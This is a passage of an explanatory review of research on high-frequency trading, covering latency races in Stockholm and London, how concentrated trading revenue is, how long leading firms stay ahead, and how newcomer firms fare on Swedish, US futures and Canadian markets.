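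To measure speed, the researchers found cases where another trader traded against one of a firm's waiting orders and, within a second, the firm sent an order in the same stock on the same exchange that executed immediately. The gap between the two trades is a reaction time, because the firm doesn't control when someone trades against its waiting order. For each firm and month, the researchers took the reaction time that only one in a thousand of the firm's reactions beat. This measures the firm's speed at its best, including the exchange's processing time. The fastest firm's figure fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

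Reaction time predicted revenue on its own, but its effect was not distinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for whether a firm was the fastest or among the fastest five. A firm outside the top five took in about 10,900 kronor a day in these stocks, a firm ranked second to fifth about 26,300, and the fastest about 51,000, or roughly $6,500 at the exchange rate of late 2014. These estimates adjust for how much the firms held, how long they held it and how often they traded aggressively.

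Within any one month, absolute speed and rank put the firms in the same order, so the regression can separate their effects mainly by testing whether revenue changes smoothly with the logarithm of reaction time or jumps at the top. The results show a jump, but its size is uncertain because there were only 16 firms. The leader's estimated advantage over the rest of the top five was 24,639 kronor, with a standard error of 12,249, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

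Other measures of speed give broadly similar results. One counts how often a firm is first to post a new order after a trade has emptied a price level, so it doesn't depend on timestamps. By that measure, the leader's advantage was even larger, at about 51,700 kronor. The single fastest firm no longer stood out reliably when speed was measured by the average of a firm's reaction times below a millisecond instead of its best time. The average may be less relevant to races, which depend on how fast a firm can be when it matters.

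The model also implies that the total revenue available doesn't shrink as every firm gets faster. Consistent with this, the firms' combined revenue in these stocks did not fall over the five years, even though the fastest reaction time fell by more than 80%.

Fast firms may have other advantages, such as better researchers, that would make them successful even if speed were worthless. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation services in March 2011 and September 2012. Some firms moved up in the speed ranking afterward and others moved down. The table shows their average results before and after.

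| Daily average | Firms that moved up | Firms that moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue before (kronor) | 9,537 | 31,557 |
| Trading revenue after (kronor) | 52,770 | 32,811 |
| Trading volume before (million kronor) | 416 | 449 |
| Trading volume after (million kronor) | 537 | 398 |

Daily revenue rose by about 42,000 kronor more for the firms that moved up, a statistically significant difference. This is the study's best causal evidence, but the researchers call it suggestive, and it comes from three cases of a firm moving up and four of a firm moving down. The upgrades were optional, and only about half of the eligible exchange members in 2012 bought the new connection immediately. A firm about to introduce a better strategy would have had more reason to buy it. The firms that moved up also started with much lower revenue, so some of their gain could be a recovery from a bad month.

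The fastest firm traded about 680 million kronor a day, compared with about 200 million for a firm outside the top five. Speed had no stable relationship with revenue per krona traded. Together, the estimates imply that the fastest firm earned about 75 kronor per million traded and a slower firm about 55, so most of the fastest firm's advantage came from winning more trades. The colocation upgrades also had a clear effect on volume, but the researchers could not reliably detect one on revenue per krona.

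The fastest firms probably make slightly better trades, as well as many more of them. In the ten seconds after a slower firm bought or sold aggressively, the price moved in its favor by about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent). For top-five firms, it moved about 0.65 basis points more. When top-five firms quoted prices, they kept about half a basis point more per trade than slower firms, which roughly broke even. Revenue per krona is a noisier measure because it depends on end-of-day prices, so it could miss a difference this small.

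These figures are trading revenue, before subtracting what firms spend on speed. If firms could enter the industry as freely as the model assumes, that spending would absorb the whole gain. Baron and colleagues collected public accounts from five large firms and found that 27% to 65% of trading revenue was left after trading costs. These margins may overstate profit, because the cost categories have no separate line for pay, and engineers who make systems faster are expensive. The sample also includes only firms successful enough to have public accounts.

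The high-frequency trading firm GETCO spent about $43 million on communications and data in 2009 and about $91 million in 2012, while its trading revenue fell from $955 million to $527 million. An arms race for speed would produce this pattern, but so would a quieter market combined with expansion into new exchanges.

### Winners and losers in London

The Swedish records show what each firm earned but not the races between firms, because a firm that arrives too late makes no trade. Ordinary order-book feeds also leave out failed attempts, but exchanges record them because they have to tell the losing firm that it was too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) was the first study to use such records. Britain's FCA used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. The final version of the study appeared in 2022.

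The data cover all 350 stocks in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond. The exchange recorded each message as it reached the outer edge of its network, which is a good point to compare speeds because the sender can't speed the message up after that.

The study defines a race as a case where at least two participants act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one must try to trade, at least one must succeed and at least one must fail. Their messages must also arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The researchers calculated the maximum gap between messages in each case by adding 29 microseconds, the fastest any firm reacted to a message from the exchange, to the exchange's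 response time. The maximum gap averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, which contains the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because small random delays inside the exchange let another one overtake it. The races in a typical FTSE 100 stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

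Few of these races could be coincidental. If messages arrived independently at their average rate, two relevant ones would fall within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day in a typical FTSE 100 stock, and not all of those pairs would meet the other conditions for a race.

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 stocks and sent the first losing message in 85% of them. The most successful firm won 21% and came first among the losers in another 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and came first among the losers in 27%. This is what one would expect if a few firms are nearly equal in speed and everyone else is too slow to compete. Either the best firm's lead was small compared with the variation from race to race, or different firms were fastest for different kinds of news. The head of a US trading firm told one of the researchers around that time that seven firms were on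 the "lead lap" in the US.

Snipers won about 90% of the races, and firms canceling their own quotes won the rest. *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) divides the six leading firms into four that mostly sniped and two that also quoted a good deal. The table gives the percentage of all trading volume in races for each pairing of the group that took a quote and the group that had posted it.

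| Firm that hit the quote | Quote from the four snipers | Quote from the two mixed firms | Quote from anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four snipers | 5.7 | 17.2 | 34.3 |
| The two mixed firms | 2.5 | 6.4 | 13.3 |
| Anyone else | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10.1 |

Leading firms hitting quotes from outside the group accounted for 47.6% of the volume, and leading firms hitting each other's quotes accounted for almost a third. Outsiders hitting leading firms' quotes accounted for only about a tenth.

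In the original model, fast firms do all the quoting, which clearly isn't what happens in London. Aquilina and colleagues showed that the same equations also allow slow firms to quote. In the earlier example, a slow firm that quotes would collect $45 an hour from investors and give up the same amount by losing all ten races. It would break even at the spread that makes fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping, so slow firms can stay in the market and supply the quotes that fast firms pick off.

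Speed helps a quoting firm mainly by letting it try to cancel a stale quote before someone trades on it. The six leading firms tried to cancel in about 35% of the races where their quotes were at stake, while other firms tried in under 8%. The researchers' best guess is that a slow firm usually learns that its quote has been hit before it realizes the quote is stale. Speed made little difference once a quote was hit. In races, leading firms lost an average of 1.70 basis points on their quotes, and the others lost 1.93. Both groups made a little money by quoting outside races.

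The London data show who won each race but not what each firm earned. The researchers valued a winning trade by the market price ten seconds later, since they couldn't see when a firm closed its position or whether it did so on another exchange. The Swedish study has data on firms' revenue but not on individual races. Together, the two studies are good evidence that small differences in speed decide who gets the time-sensitive part of the revenue, at least in European shares between 2010 and 2015.

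### What the races cost investors

The average FTSE 100 race was worth half a tick per share, or about £2 in total. About 20% of races lost the winner money when the researchers valued them a second later, so the signals that set off races are good but not perfect. Race profits across all stocks came to about £132,000 a day, and they rose and fell closely with trading volume and with how much prices moved, as the model predicts.

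This cost equals 0.42 basis points of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of the volume outside races, so someone trading £10,000 of shares outside a race pays about 53 pence. Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax on trading, because market makers have to recover their losses in races by quoting wider spreads to everybody. Traders outside races paid about 3.2 basis points in total to cross half the spread, so removing the races would cut their cost by about 17% if competition led market makers to pass on the whole saving.

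The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. A window of 50 microseconds gives a saving of 7%, and a window of 3 milliseconds gives 42%. The longer window includes races between somewhat slower firms, but it is also more likely to include responses to the first message.

Applying the same rates to all British shares gives about £60 million a year. For shares worldwide, the estimate for 2018 is about $4.8 billion, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This extrapolation assumes that revenue from races is the same fraction of trading everywhere, although US trading is split among many more exchanges, which creates more chances for one price to lag behind another. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The figures are for revenue before equipment costs,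 not the winners' profits.

### Firms that do not race

Many high-frequency trading firms don't seem to compete on speed. Baron and colleagues found that only about half of the firms in their sample reacted to events at close to the leaders' speed. The median firm's best reaction time was about 22,500 microseconds, and some firms took half a second. The group's average stayed at around 25,000 microseconds for five years while the leaders became much faster. If speed decides everything, it is hard to see why the slower firms didn't invest in it or leave.

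Measurement error may explain some of the differences in speed. A firm that rarely follows a passive trade with an aggressive one will look slower than it is. The firms also traded in many countries, and one that was slow in Stockholm might have spent its money on being fast in Chicago. But the differences are too large for measurement error to explain most of them, and they fit the variety of strategies that Boehmer and colleagues found in Canada.

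A slower firm may still earn money by being better at combining information from news and order flow, or by offering to trade larger amounts and carrying more risk. In one version of the Swedish regressions, slower firms earned more per krona traded once the researchers controlled for rank and trading style, perhaps because they made fewer, more carefully chosen trades. The result didn't hold in the other versions, so it is only weak evidence. Slow firms didn't do especially well as a group. More than a quarter of the 16 firms lost money on their trades in an average day, before costs.

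The objection therefore narrows the claim but does not refute it. A firm could survive in the Swedish market without being fast, but it was unlikely to be among the highest earners. Trading revenue from slower strategies depends on other traits, which neither the race model nor the London data identify.

### Speed since 2015

Firms have become faster since these studies. By 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, traders were measuring parts of the race in nanoseconds, and a news report that April described dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. Researchers have a harder time finding out whether races still decide as much of the revenue, because few of them can get records of failed attempts.

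*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined the public data feed of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found orders reaching the matching engine within microseconds of one another, much like the races in London. It treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm this, because the public feed leaves out the attempts that lost. Its evidence of what a race looks like still comes from the 2015 London messages.

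US stock exchanges sell direct data feeds that reach subscribers within tens of microseconds, while a slower consolidated feed combines prices from all exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a delay of about 1,128 microseconds for the consolidated feed in 2015 and 2016 and says it has since become faster. It also cites research on dark pools, private venues that don't display orders, where high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades at stale prices. Because any firm can buy a direct feed, having one gives a firm an advantage over investors but not over its main rivals.

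Cryptocurrency markets offer more recent evidence. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) points out that failed attempts are public on blockchains, so researchers can see who lost without a regulator's help. On conventional exchanges, much of the cost of the competition is hidden because firms spend their money on private networks and equipment.

*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured a kind of arbitrage on crypto exchanges that requires two steps in quick succession. In one common form of it on Binance, the most common gap between the steps, measured by trading volume, fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. A message from Binance to a server in Tokyo takes about 4 milliseconds, so the shorter gap leaves barely enough time for one round trip. These markets are far slower than London's, but the shift in speed is similar.

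Profit per sequence fell over the same period. The simple model wouldn't predict this, because in the model faster firms compete for a prize of fixed size. One possible reason for the fall is that real price gaps often open gradually, so a trader who reacts sooner catches the gap while it is still small. Competition on speed would then reduce the prize as well as decide who gets it.

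## How concentrated the revenue is and how long leaders stay ahead

Six firms won 82% of the races in London. That share doesn't show how unevenly firms divide the money or whether the same firms will be ahead next year, though people often use "winner-take-all" to mean all three.

Revenue is concentrated if a few firms earn most of it. Returns are winner-take-all if the best performer in a contest gets the whole prize, however narrow its lead. Leadership is persistent if the firms that earn the most in one period also earn the most in the next.

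Winner-take-all races, lasting leads and concentrated revenue can each occur without the other two. Suppose ten equally fast firms compete in thousands of winner-take-all races a day. Each firm ends the day with about a tenth of the revenue, and today's ranking doesn't predict tomorrow's. If the ten firms instead earn between 9.1% and 10.9% of the revenue each, in the same order every month, the leader stays ahead but earns only slightly more than the others. Finally, suppose an exchange has 100 identical connections that each earn the same amount, and every month it gives 60 of them to one firm chosen by lot. That firm earns 60% of the month's revenue without winning any race, and it has no better chance than any other firm of being chosen the next month.

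### What an index of 0.3 means

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. With *N* equal firms, the index is 1/*N*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. An index of 0.3 corresponds to about 3.3 equal firms.

The firms' actual revenue shares may be far from equal. If one firm has half the revenue, two have 15% each and four have 5% each, the index is 0.305. In general, the leader's share lies between the index and its square root, so at an index of 0.3 the leader has between 30% and 55% of the revenue.

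Baron and colleagues calculated the index for the high-frequency trading firms in their Swedish sample. The last column of the table is an approximation, the group's daily revenue divided by the average revenue per active firm.

| Half-year | Index by volume | Index by revenue | Firms active per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, first | 0.292 | 0.351 | 8 |
| 2010, second | 0.304 | 0.354 | 8 |
| 2011, first | 0.282 | 0.327 | 12 |
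| 2011, second | 0.225 | 0.275 | 10 |
| 2012, first | 0.199 | 0.282 | 12 |
| 2012, second | 0.216 | 0.306 | 13 |
| 2013, first | 0.206 | 0.334 | 12 |
| 2013, second | 0.186 | 0.298 | 13 |
| 2014, first | 0.269 | 0.328 | 11 |
| 2014, second | 0.290 | 0.344 | 11 |

The group was about as concentrated as a market with 2.8 to 3.6 equal-sized firms by revenue, and 3.3 to 5.4 by volume. An earlier study of Nasdaq market makers, cited for comparison, found a concentration index by volume that averaged 0.14 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.439.

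They also fitted a straight line to the daily values. The revenue index fell by 0.002 a year, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the volume index fell by 0.009 a year, which is only weakly significant. They describe concentration as roughly constant, which seems fair for revenue. But the volume index dipped sharply and then recovered, which a straight line doesn't show. It corresponded to 5.4 equal firms in late 2013 and to 3.4 a year later. The index ended almost where it began even though about three more firms were active each day, so the extra firms hadn't lastingly reduced concentration.

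These are shares of the high-frequency group's business, not of the whole market. The researchers cite an estimate that such firms did around 30% of Swedish trading by volume, so a firm with 30% of the group's volume would have about 9% of the market's.

### How daily luck inflates the index

Baron and colleagues calculated the index for each trading day and then averaged the days in each half-year. Suppose total revenue is the same every day and two firms take turns earning all of it. The daily index always equals 1, and so does its average, but over any two consecutive days each firm earns half the revenue and the index is 0.5. Good luck on a single day can therefore raise the average of the daily index, even if the luck evens out within a week.

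The effect could be large. Suppose 11 identical firms trade every day, and their daily revenues are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero, so that nothing but luck separates them. About half of them make money on a given day. If *n* firms do, the index among them is roughly

(π/2) / *n*,

which is 0.29 for *n* = 5.5. Allowing for variation in *n* and for the small number of firms leaves the average at about 0.29. The reported range for Sweden was 0.275 to 0.354, so firms with no lasting differences at all could produce a daily revenue index within it.

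Luck plays a large part in the daily results of many of these firms. The median firm's annualized Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with their variability, was 1.61. That is 0.10 per day, so the firm's average daily revenue was about a tenth of its day-to-day standard deviation. Luck matters much less at the top, where the 90th-percentile ratio was 11.1 annualized, or 0.70 per day.

The index also leaves out any firm that lost money that day, because including losses can produce meaningless shares. If two firms gain $100 each and a third loses $150, the total is $50 and the shares are 200%, 200% and −300%, whose squares add up to 17. But leaving out the losers also hides their losses. If five firms gain $10 each and five lose $10 each, the index is 0.2, the same as for five equally successful firms, although the ten firms together earned nothing.

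A better test is to average each firm's revenue over the whole sample first and compare the firms afterward. The index for *N* firms can be written as

(1 + *c*²) / *N*,

where *c* is the standard deviation of the firms' revenues divided by their mean. Baron and colleagues report that the 16 firms earned an average of 18,181 kronor a day, with a standard deviation of 29,519. This gives an index of about 0.22, equivalent to 4.6 equal firms. The same calculation for volume gives about 0.18. These figures are rough because they treat all 16 firms as if they had traded for the full five years, and the revenue figure includes firms with losses.

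Revenue is still clearly concentrated by this measure, since 16 equal firms would score 0.06. The average firm earned 2.6 times as much as the median firm, and the firm at the 90th percentile earned almost nine times as much as the median. But the daily indices overstate how much of the revenue goes to the leaders.

### How long a lead lasts

To measure persistence, Baron and colleagues subtracted the group's average from each firm's monthly revenue and divided by the standard deviation across firms. This gave each firm's position relative to the others, which they used to predict its position the following month. A coefficient of 1 means every firm keeps its position, and 0 means one month's position doesn't help predict the next. The estimate was 0.631, with a standard error of 0.113.

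A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, about 0.63 standard deviations above it the next. The previous month's revenue explains about 40% of the variation between firms. If revenues followed a bell curve, a firm with above-average revenue would have about a 72% chance of being above average again a month later. Real revenues are more skewed, so the 72% figure is only a guide to what the 0.63 coefficient means.

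From one day to the next, the coefficient for revenue is only 0.235. Comparing the two figures helps to separate lasting advantages from luck. If each day's lead merely carried over in part to the next day, a daily coefficient of 0.235 would imply a monthly one of about 0.01. If each firm had a permanent level of success plus independent luck each day, the monthly coefficient over 21 trading days would be

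21 × 0.235 / (1 + 20 × 0.235) ≈ 0.87.

The estimate of 0.63 is much closer to the second figure, so the firms seem to differ in ways that last for weeks. But either their positions also shift or their luck lasts for more than a day.

We still can't tell from this how long a leader stays ahead. If a lead shrank at the same rate every month, only 6% of it would be left after six months. But the same coefficient could come from permanent differences between firms combined with luck that varies independently each month. In that case, a firm's position today would predict its position in five years as well as it predicts next month's. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing firms' positions over longer gaps.

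Firms that earned more in total tended to keep doing so, but firms that earned unusually high revenue per krona traded generally did not. The monthly persistence coefficient for revenue per krona is 0.106, which is not reliably different from zero. This pattern fits the earlier finding that fast firms earn more mainly by winning more trades.

### The futures study and its changing language

Before the Swedish study, the same line of research used records from the US futures regulator. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) examined the S&P 500 futures contract. The paper's April 2014 draft covers 85 high-frequency "firms" between August 2010 and August 2012. Each "firm" is a trading account, and some companies had several.

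Accounts are "aggressive" if more than 60% of their volume came from executing against orders already waiting in the book, "passive" if less than 20% did, and "mixed" otherwise. The table shows the Herfindahl index within each type. Like the Swedish indices, these are averages of daily values that leave out accounts with losses. The 2012 columns cover only July and August.

| Type of account | Revenue, 2010 | Revenue, 2012 | Volume, 2010 | Volume, 2012 |
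|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Mixed | 0.287 | 0.412 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Passive | 0.287 | 0.545 | 0.129 | 0.331 |

The passive accounts seem to have become much more concentrated, although one paragraph of the earlier draft describes their concentration as both rising and falling.

A high index within a type doesn't mean that one account dominates the market. To combine the types, one multiplies each index by the square of that type's share of the group's volume and adds the results. In August 2010, the aggressive accounts did 28% of the group's trading, the mixed accounts 56% and the passive accounts 16%. The combined volume index is therefore about

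0.28² × 0.200 + 0.56² × 0.239 + 0.16² × 0.129 ≈ 0.09,

or roughly 11 equal accounts. With the 2012 figures it is again about 0.09. The sharp rise among passive accounts hardly affects the total because they did so little of the trading. A similar calculation for revenue, using averages over the whole period, gives about 0.14, or seven equal accounts. That figure is probably too low, because each type's share of revenue varied a lot from day to day. Combining accounts that belong to the same company would raise both indices further.

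The futures results also show persistence. The monthly coefficients for revenue were 0.42 for aggressive accounts, 0.33 for mixed ones and 0.62 for passive ones. The 2012 draft is more useful on duration because it covers longer horizons. In it, Baron and colleagues found that past revenue stopped predicting an account's results after 30 days for aggressive accounts, two months for passive ones and half a year for mixed ones.

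These regressions also controlled for how much each account traded, so they don't establish that aggressive traders lose their lead within a month. If an account stays ahead by trading more than its rivals, the control removes that advantage from the estimate.

A simpler comparison in the same draft suggests the opposite. Aggressive and mixed accounts that ranked in the top third in August 2010 and stayed in the market continued to earn more than other accounts of their type over the next two years, but top-third passive accounts did not. By January 2012, every aggressive or mixed account from the original bottom third had left, so the later comparisons include only accounts that did well enough to remain.

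The researchers found no reliable difference between accounts in the top third and the rest in how predictable revenue was from day to day. The persistence coefficients describe the whole ranking, so a firm that regularly earns little is as persistent as one that regularly earns a lot.

The 2012 draft described the industry's concentration as "winners-take-all." In their 2014 abstract, Baron and colleagues called the pattern of revenue "consistent with winner-takes-all industry structure." Their evidence was that returns were heavily skewed toward the top accounts, revenue was concentrated and performance persisted, but all of this could also happen if some firms had more capital or better researchers. The London messages are more direct evidence of winner-take-all returns, because they show who came second in each race and got nothing.

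Later versions, which use the Swedish data, are more cautious. In one draft's abstract, Baron and colleagues describe concentration as "high and non-declining." In the 2017 version, they describe revenue as "disproportionally accumulating to a few firms." In the published paper's abstract, they say that differences in relative latency account for large differences in trading performance, which doesn't require one firm to take all the revenue.

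In the 2017 version, Baron and colleagues still cite the earlier futures findings as a sign that their conclusions hold in more than one kind of market. But the softer wording describes the evidence better, because several firms can win enough races to share the revenue even if each race is winner-take-all.

### Evidence that competition keeps margins thin

Concentrated revenue also doesn't prove that firms earn large rents, meaning income beyond what they need to stay in business. In the simple race model, for example, firms can spend everything they earn on speed.

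The Canadian study by Boehmer, Li and Saar (published in 2018) gives some reason to think rents are modest. It identified three common strategies, each with between four and five firms on average. A market maker that charges a wide spread when several similar firms are quoting will lose business to them. Baron and colleagues cite the study as evidence that competition within a strategy affects the market, because more competition was associated with lower volatility and a shift of trading toward newer exchanges.

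The Swedish figures give more direct evidence of pressure on margins. The group's revenue per million kronor traded fell from about 100 kronor in early 2010 to 44 in late 2014, while its daily volume tripled from 1.6 billion to 4.9 billion kronor. Each firm was trading far more to earn a similar amount. Margins can thus fall sharply without reducing the leaders' share of total revenue.

The Canadian evidence is therefore more informative about the typical firm than about the best one. Two firms can follow the same strategy and still earn very different amounts if one is slightly faster. Four of the six leading firms in London mostly picked off stale quotes, and together they still won most of the races. The 17 Canadian firms that fitted none of the common strategies may also have had profitable niches to themselves. A count of firms per strategy can't show how much any of them kept after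 paying for equipment and staff.

### From single markets to whole companies

Company accounts combine a firm's business in every market. The table gives trading revenue from the five sets of accounts that Baron and colleagues collected. Figures are in millions of dollars, except those for Flow Traders, a Dutch firm that reports in euros. GETCO merged with Knight Capital to form KCG.

| Firm | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
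|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETCO | 955 | 865 | 897 | 527 | – | – | – |
| KCG | – | – | – | – | 904 | 1,274 | 1,180 |
| Virtu | – | – | 449 | 582 | 624 | 685 | 758 |
| Flow Traders | – | – | – | 125 | 201 | 241 | 400 |
| Jump Trading | – | 512 | – | – | – | – | – |

In 2011, GETCO's revenue was twice Virtu's. A year later it had fallen by 41%, and Virtu had overtaken GETCO. A large company-wide lead can disappear within a year, although one case doesn't show how often this happens. By 2013, GETCO's successor was well ahead of Virtu again, but only after a merger had added another firm's business.

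Press reports put the combined 2025 trading revenue of three of the largest firms, Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, above $60 billion. That is an average of more than $20 billion each, about 16 times what KCG earned in 2014. All three are private, so outsiders rely largely on what reporters learn from people close to the firms or from documents prepared for lenders. Virtu and Flow Traders are listed on stock exchanges and publish accounts.

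The three firms' $60 billion doesn't prove that the industry has become more concentrated, because concentration also depends on what everyone else earned. If the industry's total revenue was $100 billion, the three firms had 60% of it, and the Herfindahl index was at least 0.12. If the total was $180 billion, they had a third, and the index could have been as low as 0.04. Nobody publishes a reliable total, partly because it is unclear which firms and which parts of their business to include.

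The figures also mix different activities. According to the filings that Baron and colleagues used, only 67% to 74% of KCG's revenue came from trading with its own money, compared with 95% or more at Virtu. The 2025 totals cover more than high-frequency trading, so they are only an upper bound on its revenue. Yearly totals also don't show bad months, such as July 2026, when Jane Street made a loss.

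Even with perfect accounts, global shares would not be comparable with the Swedish ones. If ten markets had equal revenue and a different firm earned all of it in each, the index would be 1 in every market but only 0.1 for the ten together. Pooling markets can lower the index but can never raise it above the revenue-weighted average of the separate markets. A high global index would therefore be strong evidence that at least some markets were concentrated, but a low one could mean either that each market had many competitors or that each had a different dominant firm.

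## What happens to firms that enter

By late 2014, about three more high-frequency trading firms were active in Swedish stocks on a typical day than in early 2010, yet revenue was about as concentrated as before. One possible reason is that newcomers usually do badly. To test this, we need to distinguish three kinds of entry: a new firm starts up, an existing firm enters a new market (for example, by connecting to the Stockholm exchange for the first time), or a firm starts trading another stock in a market where it is already active.

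Most of the evidence is about existing firms that enter a market or start trading another stock. Researchers know much less about startups, because trading records begin only once a firm has the staff, software and connections to trade.

### Newcomers to a Swedish stock

Baron and colleagues compared newcomers with established firms in the same stock on the same day. They looked separately at a firm's first, second and third months in a stock. The table adds each estimated difference to the average for established firms.

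| Time since the firm began trading the stock | Daily revenue in the stock (kronor) | Daily chance of stopping | Reaction time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | −470 | 0.20% | 59 |
| Second month | −1,620 | 0.20% | 149 |
| Third month | 650 | 0.03% | 38 |
| Longer | 1,430 | 0.05% | 15 |

An established firm earned about 1,430 kronor a day in a stock (roughly $210 at the average exchange rate of those years), while the average newcomer seems to have lost money on its trades in its first two months. Those losses could be due to chance, but the gap between newcomers and established firms in those months is statistically significant. By the third month, the gap in revenue is no longer distinguishable from zero.

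Newcomers were also more likely to stop trading the stock. The results table in the 2017 paper gives the increase in thousandths, which works out to an extra 0.15 percentage points a day in the first month, or about 3% over 21 trading days. The paper's text overstates the daily probability as 1.4%, which would compound to 1 − 0.986²¹, or about 26%, over the month.

Only the table's scale is possible. With 16 firms and 25 stocks, there are at most 400 pairs of a firm and a stock, and each pair can have only one exit, because the researchers ignored gaps in trading and counted the last day a firm traded a stock as its exit. On the table's scale, the rate for established firms implies about 130 exits over the whole sample. A rate ten times higher would imply about 1,280, which is more than the maximum of 400.

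Including the ordinary risk, a newcomer had about a 4% chance of stopping in its first month and an 8% chance of stopping within two, compared with about 1% and 2% for an established firm. Stopping means only that the firm gave up one stock, and it could still trade the other 24 and shares in other countries. A successful firm that tries all 25 stocks and keeps the 20 that make money adds five exits to the data.

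Baron and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and established firms in revenue per krona traded. They took this as a sign that newcomers trade about as well as other firms but win fewer opportunities. The estimate is too imprecise to show this. Established firms earned 77 kronor per million traded. Newcomers earned an estimated 97 kronor less in their first month, with a standard error of 210, so the results are compatible with anything from newcomers losing about 430 kronor per million to earning about 390.

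Slow reactions may explain some of the newcomers' low revenue. But the researchers measured each firm's speed once a month and applied the same figure to every stock it traded. The newcomers' reaction times therefore reflect which firms were adding stocks, not whether a firm reacts more slowly in a stock it has just entered. A few very slow firms could account for much of the difference in average reaction time. That would also explain why the newcomers' average more than doubles in the second month, though one would expect it to fall if they were learning.

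Revenue appears to improve with experience, although the rise between the second and third months could easily be chance. If the rise is real, it could come from adaptation by the firms that stay or from selection, as the worst newcomers leave. Selection can't explain much of it, because only about 4% of newcomers stop in the second month. For their exit alone to raise the average from −1,620 to 650 kronor, each would have had to lose more than 50,000 kronor a day in a single stock, about three times what the average firm earned in all 25 stocks together.

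Other evidence also suggests that firms need a month or two to adjust. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation, reaction times kept falling after the upgrade and did not settle until the second month. Baron and colleagues inferred that firms take time to adopt and exploit new technology. The firms in Stockholm already knew the exchange and its stocks.

Baron and colleagues found a similar pattern in one US market, S&P 500 futures. New trading accounts earned substantially less than established ones and were more likely to leave, though a new account may belong to a company that had traded the contract for years. Newcomers also competed with experienced rivals. In August 2010, aggressive high-frequency accounts made about 44% of their short-term gains from other high-frequency accounts.

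Both studies probably miss the quickest failures. The Swedish sample leaves out firms with fewer than 50 days of substantial trading. The futures sample includes only accounts that typically traded more than 5,000 contracts a day, worth about $250 million. A firm that gave up within a few weeks, or never grew that large, would not appear, so a newcomer's prospects are likely to be worse than these figures suggest.

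### Entry into a new exchange

A new firm has fewer rivals on a new exchange. In *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* (2013), Albert Menkveld studied a single high-frequency market maker that began trading Dutch stocks in July 2007. It traded on Euronext, the established exchange, and on Chi-X, a new rival with low fees, and took part in 14.4% of all trades in these stocks. Per trade, it earned €1.55 from the spread after fees and lost €0.68 when prices moved against its positions, for a profit of about €0.88.

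Bid-ask spreads narrowed after the firm arrived. Chi-X, the new exchange, needed someone to post competitive prices, and the firm needed a cheap place to trade, so each helped the other grow. This makes it hard to separate their effects on spreads. Menkveld argued that new exchanges had become easier to start because a computer can check a rival market's prices at almost no cost. The trading firm GETCO called the barriers to entry for new markets "very small".

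Menkveld's case has one entrant, while *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) examines what happens as more arrive. It uses records from Alpha, a Canadian exchange that opened in November 2008 and handled about a fifth of the country's trading by January 2010. No high-frequency trading firms used Alpha in its first five months, but 11 had arrived by September 2012. Since each firm could enter many stocks, the study has 1,121 entries across 279 stocks. On a day when a firm started trading new stocks, it typically added seven, and one firm added 81.

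The exchange's records gave each firm an anonymous code. Brogaard and Garriott classified a firm as high-frequency if it held little of its daily volume overnight and often switched between buying and selling. They dated a firm's entry to the first day it traded at least 1,000 shares of a stock, and counted the entry only if the firm kept trading the stock for the next three months. Because they excluded firms that quit sooner, they could measure how successful entry affects a market but not how often entry fails.

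The firms chose which stocks to enter, so spreads in those stocks might have narrowed anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared each stock with a similar one on Alpha that no high-frequency firm entered at about the same time. A stock's volume, spread and volatility predicted fairly well how many firms would eventually trade it, but hardly predicted when they would arrive. This makes it less likely that the firms arrived when spreads were already about to narrow.

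The table shows the changes in the first month after a firm's arrival. The last column covers only newcomers that mostly posted quotes, and gives the change in the effective spread for traders who weren't high-frequency firms. The effective spread is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best quotes.

| Order of arrival in the stock | All high-frequency firms' share of volume (percentage points) | Share of the firms already there (percentage points) | Effective spread for other traders (basis points) |
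|---|---|---|---|
| Second | +4.9 | −5.1 | −38.4 |
| Third | +3.3 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Fourth or later | +2.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The second firm took about half of its volume from the firm already there. Later arrivals took much less from their rivals. The third firm still narrowed spreads by a statistically significant amount, but the effect of a fourth or later firm was not distinguishable from zero. Alpha needed about four firms before its spreads were comparable to those on the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange. The effects of the second firm lasted all three months of the study.

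Newcomers that mostly traded against other people's quotes had little measurable effect. Three of the nine estimates for them were at least weakly statistically significant, and all three showed narrower effective spreads.

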